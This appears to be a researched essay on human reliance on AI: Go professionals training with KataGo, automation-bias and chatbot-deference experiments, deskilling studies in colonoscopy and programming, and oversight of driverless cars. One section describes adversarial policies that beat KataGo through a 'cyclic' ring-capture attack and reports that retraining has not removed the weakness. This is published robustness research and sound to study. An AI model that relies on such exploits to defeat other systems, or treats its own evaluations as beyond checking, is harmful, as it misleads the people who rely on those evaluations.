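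A match in July 2026 offers a rough check that doesn't depend on a program's scoring. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a free program that most professionals use and many consider the strongest. He started each game with two extra stones, an advantage of roughly 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports that he had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10 percent, and that today's KataGo is rated about three stones stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016.

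Taken literally, these figures imply that a player who can compete evenly with KataGo when given two stones is about one stone stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1. That would be a remarkable improvement in ten years, but the three-stone rating is only an estimate, and three games are a very small sample. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) adds that some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary, and that Shin Jin-seo had spent months studying KataGo specifically. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he had called an even game against AI impossible to win at present.

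Professionals probably do play better than they did in 2015, especially in the opening. Nobody has managed to separate how much of this is understanding and how much is memory. The programs have not made professionals worse at playing unaided, although the handover argument would imply that they should have if relying on a stronger machine automatically eroded skill. One reason is that tournaments still require professionals to play without help.

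### Studying with the program

Before AlphaGo, the best way to study was to play a professional and go over the game together afterwards. The Korean newspaper 세계일보 reports in *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, its look back over the ten years since, that professionals now run their games through KataGo or a similar program. They concentrate on the "blue spot", the move the program gives the highest chance of winning, and try to work out why it is best. Studying in groups has become less common, and Sosohoe, a long-standing research circle of professionals, has lost the basis for its activities. Players have practically discarded the old joseki.

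Openings have converged across professional Go, and players train by reproducing AI programs' moves as closely as they can, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a February 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review. Shin Jin-seo chooses the same move as AI more than 37 percent of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

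That number is hard to interpret on its own. Nearly two thirds of his moves differ from the program's first choice, though many of those may be almost as good. Without the same figure for a champion of the 1990s, we can't tell how much he owes to imitation. The second game of his match with KataGo gives a better idea of what players have now memorized. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo began one of the long modern corner sequences, and Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which time a quarter of the board was settled.

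Games haven't become identical, however. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in South Korea, told the Segye Ilbo that fights in the centre of the board have become more common. Nobody can follow a program's plan for a whole game, so players depart from it at some point, and the fighting often starts then.

Players also adopt moves they can't explain. *Article* (towforce, 2026), a forum post that reproduces parts of the MIT Technology Review feature, includes a remark by a top professional that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". 세계일보's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026) reports that the veteran champion Lee Chang-ho advises players to ask why a program chose a move and to make the idea their own. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that the move was right. When a student can't find the reason for a teacher's move,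 the teacher may have been wrong, but most professionals no longer take that possibility seriously with a program.

The same programs make cheating easy, especially online, and cases of illegal use in professional games have increased. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* applied its scoring to a match in which a professional had used AI help, to see whether the scoring could detect cheating as well as learning. Detection gets harder as honest players memorise more, because a long run of perfect moves is no longer suspicious in itself.

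### Careers, and what Lee Sedol has said

Lee Sedol recalls in *8 years later*, an essay on Google's website, that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match (Lee, 2024). Access to good training may also have become fairer, since anyone can use a program to analyse their games without belonging to a strong study circle. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) notes that in 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, but one case is too little to show that AI caused her success.

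Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, an article in a Korean business daily, says he did so largely because AI had changed what it meant to be a professional. He had assumed he would contribute to Go's technical development and general direction. After 2016, a champion could still win tournaments and earn a living, but he could no longer expect to discover how the game ought to be played. In the passage towforce reproduces, Lee says he learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

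This supports part of Henry Kissinger's worry that a machine playing only to win would lead people to want only victory from the game. But Lee is one player, and an unusually proud and inventive one. Shin Jin-seo, who was 15 or 16 when AlphaGo played in Seoul, still talks about the charm of bold, unexpected human moves.

Lee's later remarks about AI are mixed. In 2024 he was impressed by it but feared it could change how people value creativity and originality, The Decoder reported. In December 2025 he told an audience in Korea that people must set the direction and take final responsibility, according to The Asia Business Daily. *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”* (김, 2026) covers a talk Lee gave at Seoul National University in March 2026. He described the play of Go programs since 2020 as close to divine and said he could not bring himself to doubt their moves. He also thought AI was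 leading people beyond their old limits.

That same month he returned to the hotel where he had played AlphaGo, for an event organised by an AI company. He talked to its system for about 20 minutes and, without writing any code, had it build a Go program around a free engine. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* quotes his impression that the program was already stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. He still insisted that "the human game can continue", because every human move reflects some of the player's personality.

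In April 2026, Lee Sedol appeared with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at an event held by Google Korea. Lee said there that people should be careful not to let AI take the initiative in thinking, according to 경향신문's *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌···“AI로 새로운 르네상스” “생각 주도권 뺏겨선 안 돼”* (2026). That advice is harder to follow in Go than almost anywhere else. In most work, people can let a machine find the best method and still keep the initiative by deciding what the method is for. The aim of a Go game is always the same, so most of the thinking is working out which moves are good.

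### The attacks on KataGo

Lee also said at Seoul National University that he played one move in game four purely to provoke a bug in AlphaGo, and would never have played it against a person. Six years after that game, Tony Wang and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, turned this idea into a method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

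Its best-known method is the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human would see the danger to the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and then loses a large part of the board at once.

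More computation does not fix the problem. The attack could still succeed when KataGo made ten million visits before each move, where a visit is roughly one look at a possible future position. A strong Go player on the team also learned the pattern and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without computer assistance.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence. After further training, the attacking program won 65 percent of its games against the KataGo of December 2023, at 4,096 visits per move. The developer added examples of the new attack in February 2024. Another version of the attacker then won 56 percent of its games against the KataGo of May 2024, even with 65,536 visits per move. The rings had different shapes, but a human could still have dealt with them easily.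 The paper concludes that the extra training makes attacks harder and may reduce the number that work, but has not removed the weakness.

The attacks change little for competitive Go. They gave no evidence that people could outplay the programs in a normal game, and by 2026 no professional expected to beat a strong program on even terms. Shin Jin-seo had a head start in his two wins, and reports of them describe solid territorial play and a well-timed fight. They mention no ring-based attack.

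The attacks matter more for the use of these programs to evaluate positions. Professionals trust KataGo's evaluations because it wins, but the attacks show that a program can win almost every ordinary game and still be wrong about a position that an amateur would understand. People have exploited this error by hand, so they have not lost all ability to check the programs' evaluations. But Wang and colleagues needed a second program, built for the purpose, to find the error.

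### Who controls the game now

Players still choose their own moves. In the third game of his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo had prepared a reply to its opening that he knew gave him a high chance of winning. After thinking for 2 minutes and 25 seconds, he played something else because he wanted a new path. He later said that KataGo probably knew the way and he didn't, according to 경향신문's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. He won the game by eleven and a half points.

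People also set the rules. The organisers of that match gave the human a two-stone head start and five hours, and the program 20 seconds a move. Go federations forbid players to consult a program during a game. Chess players have gone further by changing the game itself. Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* reports that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, and that every slow game of the 2018 world championship ended in a draw. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, now promotes a version of chess that shuffles the starting position, which makes most memorised openings useless.

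Professional players now largely rely on programs to judge which moves are good. They each had a good reason to start training with AI, without any federation voting for the change, and anyone who refuses now will probably lose to those who didn't. To reverse this, players would have to agree not to use the programs at home, and nobody could enforce that agreement. This matches the handover argument's claim that reasonable choices can add up to something that individuals can't reverse. But if control is defined as reliably reaching one's goals, most players have lost little, because they are stronger than before and still want to win. The players who lost most are those who, like Lee, wanted to work out for themselves how Go should be played.

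Society is a much harder case than Go. Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. The result therefore shows whether a program's advice was good. A program that ranks job applicants can't be tested this way, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Go players can also experiment with little risk, since a lost game harms nobody else and the next one starts from an empty board.

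Go also had protection that most occupations lack. People watch professional Go because people are playing it, so the federations had good reason to keep programs out of the games, and professionals had to stay good at playing without them. A shipping company's customers don't care whether a person chose the route. KataGo also gains nothing when players depend on it, whereas a company that sells advice may profit from customers who can no longer do without it. People kept control of the rules in Go, but this is weak evidence that they will keep control where fewer of these conditions hold.

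## Experiments on reliance and loss of skill

Go players study with programs that are almost never wrong, so their games are little evidence of what people do when a machine makes a mistake. Psychologists can test this directly by having a machine give wrong answers on chosen occasions and counting how many people follow it. Researchers have also taken machines away after a period of use to see what people can still do alone.

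### Obeying a faulty aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a classic experiment of this kind. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid, which displayed a message at each of these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

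The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments showed the mistake. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not announce it. The students knew the aid could miss events. On average they thought it announced about 81 percent of them, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors.

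Aviation Today (2000) thought the result should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about six more wrong where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, these gains and losses would cancel out once the aid was wrong about a fifth of the time. So relying on the aid was reasonable, even though it led the students to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

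The main weakness is that the participants were students earning course credit, who were not responsible for real passengers. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers had already found such errors among professional pilots who flew with "glass cockpits", where screens replace most of the dials. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to remember seeing confirming signals that had not been there.

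### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

The students knew how to read a gauge but didn't look at it. People who supervise a machine for years may have a worse problem, which Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*. She considered industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched a computer run the plant may handle it like a beginner. He will also have to take over when something has already failed and the situation calls for unusual actions.

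Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. Companies install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet they expect the operator to judge those decisions.

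Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

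Bainbridge gives detailed reasons why a formal right to overrule a machine may be of little use. The argument relies on other people's studies, however, and includes no figure for how fast skill disappears. Drivers of partly automated cars and soldiers who oversee automated weapons face a similar problem.

### When people distrust machines

People don't always defer to machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, which were sometimes their own. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They had also seen it make mistakes, and people lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

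Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In six experiments, people made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's generally hadn't seen the algorithm make any. The preference for algorithms also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment rather than another adviser's. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Non-experts who can't see a machine's mistakes are therefore the people most likely to defer to it. Both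 teams used brief estimation and forecasting tasks, which provide little evidence about how trust develops over months of use.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

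In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80 percent of the time. People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 percent of the puzzles where it was right and 32 percent where it was wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, scoring 77 out of 100 for confidence, compared with 65 for people working alone.

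Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The 80 percent figure exaggerates it, because people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of those who followed the chatbot would probably have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure. Deferring did not clearly make people less accurate overall. The average of 71 and 32 percent is about 51, so even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they did slightly better than the 46 percent they scored without one.

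Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed that benefit by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Few texts mention such things, so the language model made up its answers. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 people, some of them also gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one:

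| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Requests for AI advice, out of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | – |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 5.3 |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 4.5 |

People with access to the AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. In another experiment, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when the AI was available and no money was at stake. The results were much the same when the AI gave advice unprompted, as it does above many search results.

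Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be called sensible delegation, because the advice was so bad. But the participants could not have known how bad it was, and asking a chatbot about a film is reasonable. It is more worrying that people with the AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it. Some of them must have given a wrong answer when they knew the right one or could have worked it out. The experiments used only one kind of question, and nobody has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with an AI that is usually right.

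### What makes people check

Small payments made people ask the chatbot less often and raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 16 percent, still well below the 27 percent that people offered the same payments got without the chatbot. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave combined payments with feedback on each puzzle. This improved people's performance, but the chatbot's mistakes still lowered it.

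Feedback can show people that an assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which people discussed questions with assistants that had different records of accuracy. When participants learned after each conversation whether the assistant had been right, they adjusted how much they relied on it. The second experiment, which recruited 144 psychology students, left out this feedback. People's confidence then moved towards the assistant's position by 43 to 46 percentage points, whatever the assistant's record. People could to some extent tell good arguments from bad, since an assistant they had not met before persuaded them more often when it argued for the truth. This agrees with Dietvorst's result, in which people also became wary only of mistakes they could see.

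Telling people to be careful has mostly not worked. In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Errors did not fall measurably when students had a partner, were told to verify every message, or saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who were taught about automation bias beforehand obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. Mosier and colleagues tried to make the professional pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

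The wording of a reminder can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think while they wrote with an AI. People were best at judging whether the AI's work contained errors when the prompts were about its assumptions. They did worse with "what if" prompts than with no prompts, although few of the differences in overreliance were statistically significant.

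These findings are a problem for organisations that keep a human in the loop as a safeguard. Someone who approves nearly everything adds little protection, and adding a second approver may not help. Organisations would probably do better to show staff the machine's past mistakes, but this requires a record of those mistakes.

### Learning with help

Reliance can also stop people from acquiring a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial in which programmers learned an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year, according to InfoQ (2026). They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

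Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, reports on its website that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a study of this type. The biggest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill that a programmer most needs to supervise an AI's code. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but this difference was not statistically significant.

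How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The trial's main weakness is its length. It covered a single hour with a chat window, as The Decoder points out, so it can't show whether the gap would persist after a month on the job. Programming agents that do more of the work by themselves could widen the gap.

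*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Cheaper help led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Here too, people chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may come from existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

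Both experiments measured people failing to gain a skill, rather than deskilling in the strict sense, which is the loss of a skill they already had. In the handover argument, failing to gain a skill may be the more serious problem, because someone who has forgotten a skill can at least practise it again.

### The colonoscopy studies

The most cited evidence of deskilling comes from hospitals in Poland. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of their performance is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

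In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI system, which doctors then used in some procedures but not others. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided procedures before the change (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). The rate fell by six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

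*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way and treats the result as an early signal. The study was observational and compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, for example, or detection may have been changing for seasonal or other reasons unrelated to AI.

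A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the clinics took it away, across 5,013 procedures in total. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

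| | Before AI | During the AI period | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% (AI off) | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% (AI on) | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% (AI on) | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted figure was 0.69, which is below that interval. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a lasting loss of that size, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

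Both studies may be right, because they measured doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used AI. This habit could carry over into the next unaided procedure and fade after a few weeks of working without AI.

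The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and three of the seven less experienced ones did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. They were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

If the loss is temporary, a hospital can take the task back, though its doctors will miss some growths while they readjust. But every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and those in Poland were experienced, so both groups resemble Bainbridge's former manual operators. Neither study tested people who had used AI since they began learning the job.

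### From one person to a society

All these participants deferred within limits that other people had set. The researchers chose the task and knew the right answers, and the clinics in Norway could remove the AI whenever they wanted. If a thousand people each follow a wrong answer, that alone does not mean society has lost control, because other people may catch their mistakes.

That protection could fail if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose that 101 people vote on yes-or-no questions, and each of them, judging independently, is right 60 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Now suppose that everyone votes as the same program recommends, and the program is right 90 percent of the time. Each person is right more often than before, but the majority is now right only 90 percent of the time. The group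 makes five times as many wrong decisions, although everyone had a good reason to follow the program. If only 20 of the 101 follow it, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time.

The numbers are invented, and real voters are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to each other. But the example shows why experiments that report only how often individuals follow a machine, as most do, are not enough to draw conclusions about society as a whole. Researchers would also need to know how often many people make the same error because they followed the same machine, and whether anyone outside the group can still notice it.

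They would also need to follow skills over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the obstacle: controlled trials can measure whether people are learning, but only in small groups, while companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what any of them could do alone. The paper claims only that the usual data would not show AI eroding learning on a large scale, not that this is already happening.

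Competitive programming comes closer than most fields to having the right records for studying loss of skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete without supervision, from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can produce equally good work on the website although only one has learned anything, so Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that forbid AI and are supervised in person. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI alongside their own practice and excluding those who use it as a replacement. The study is observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the difference in skill.

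Most workplaces have no equivalent of a supervised contest. A hospital that wanted to know whether it could still manage without its AI would have to switch the system off for some months and count what its doctors found, including doctors who had never worked without it.

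## Who controls a self-driving car

California has twice withdrawn permission for driverless cars that were already carrying passengers, so there is a record of what happens when people take control back from these machines. In 2016, commentators cited driverless cars as one sign that humans were handing over control. Whether they are such a sign depends partly on the car, because "self-driving" can mean a car that somebody must supervise or one with nobody at the wheel.

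### Supervised and driverless cars

SAE International, an association of engineers, distinguishes six levels of driving automation:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects mistakes |
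| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain areas or conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving, anywhere a person could drive | Nothing |

The levels describe who does what, not how well they do it. A Level 2 car may go for weeks without a mistake, but the person in the driver's seat still has to watch it constantly. Tesla sells private owners a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The owner is on the loop, supervising the system, while the passenger in a Level 4 taxi is out of the loop.

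Keeping a person on the loop did not prevent the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber hoped to do without drivers eventually, but at this stage it paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and step in when necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while their own system was driving, and relied on the operator instead. The operator was streaming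 a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. Her failure was the one Bainbridge had described in control rooms, where people can't keep watching a machine that almost never requires them to act, and nothing suggests that she had lost the skill to brake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they are blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. It matters that the operator could have stopped the car, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

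A Level 4 car avoids this problem by having no supervisor, so someone else has to hold whatever control the supervisor was supposed to have.

### One driverless trip

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. For a passenger who takes one of its cars across San Francisco, the decisions fall out like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who sets the limits | Who can change it |
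| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to go | Passenger | Waymo and the state, which approve the service area | Passenger, even during the ride |
| Which streets to take | Car | Waymo | Waymo; the passenger can add a stop or get out |
| When to brake | Car | Waymo, within traffic law | Nobody, in the time available |
| What to do at an unclear scene | Car, sometimes on a remote worker's advice | Waymo | Car, by rejecting the advice |
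| Whether the fleet runs tonight | Waymo | State permits | Waymo or the state |
| Whether driverless taxis may operate | Two state agencies | State law | The same agencies, or the legislature |
| Whether to recall the software | Waymo, often under federal pressure | Federal law | Federal regulators, who can reopen the case |

The two state agencies are the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. When Waymo wanted to expand to San Diego, the DMV approved the larger area, but the company still had to wait for the commission, CBS News reported.

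Braking is the clearest case of a decision that has passed to the machine. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour near a school in Santa Monica braked but hit a child who had run out between two stopped vehicles. The child got up and walked to the kerb. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. No remote worker could have prevented the collision. At that speed a car covers about 25 feet a second, and a signal takes roughly 0.15 seconds each way, so even if the worker had reacted instantly, the car would have gone more than seven feet before a command arrived. This illustrates Wiener's point about fast machines, although a passenger in an ordinary taxi couldn't have braked in time either.

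Human drivers decide for themselves whether to go slightly over the speed limit or wave a pedestrian across. Waymo decides these things once for all its cars, which are designed to keep to the posted limit. This moves small decisions from millions of drivers to one company, though most people would call it an improvement.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Waymo has too few remote workers on duty for them to be driving its cars, though some people suspect that driverless cars are operated this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February of that year, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Even if the workers did nothing else, they would have less than two minutes for each ride.

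The company described its remote workers' job in a letter to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. They don't watch the cars continuously. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends them a question, and a worker answers or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. The software resolves most of its questions before a worker replies. About half of the workers are in the Philippines, but only American staff handle collisions and other emergencies.

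Waymo's workers cannot steer or brake a moving car. The company has built a tool that would let specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but it told the senator that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a robotaxi directly at up to ten miles an hour as a last resort.

Advice from remote staff can affect whether a self-driving car obeys the law. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, as the law requires. Its software then prompted remote staff to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*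 (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the worker answered.

The car had correctly stopped, but it moved again on a human worker's advice. Markey's office thinks the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their systems ignore dangerous advice. I think the problem is narrower. A car can reject a path when it detects a cyclist in the way, but this car had sent the question because its software could not answer it with confidence. It therefore had no good grounds for rejecting the worker's answer, and for a few seconds the worker was effectively making the decision.

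All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to reveal how often their remote staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number is not very informative, since the car resolves so many of its own requests. But without that figure, a regulator can't judge how much the service depends on human judgment.

### The fleet and the forecasts of 2016

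Several predictions about self-driving cars did not come true. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. John Zimmer, a founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

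Driverless taxis arrived later and in fewer places than predicted. By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and its fleet had grown to 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, or about 357,000 a week, but nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run competing services.

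Waymo has grown fast, but from a small base of about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, its cars accounted for about one mile in 16,000. A handover of the roads to driverless cars is therefore still a forecast. Carmakers' missed deadlines are also weak evidence against the idea that delegation advances by itself, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to meet them and couldn't.

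### The safety case

The best reason to let a machine drive is that people are bad at it. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, many because somebody was drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If driverless cars crash much less often, then refusing them also leads to deaths and injuries, including among pedestrians, who didn't choose who would be driving.

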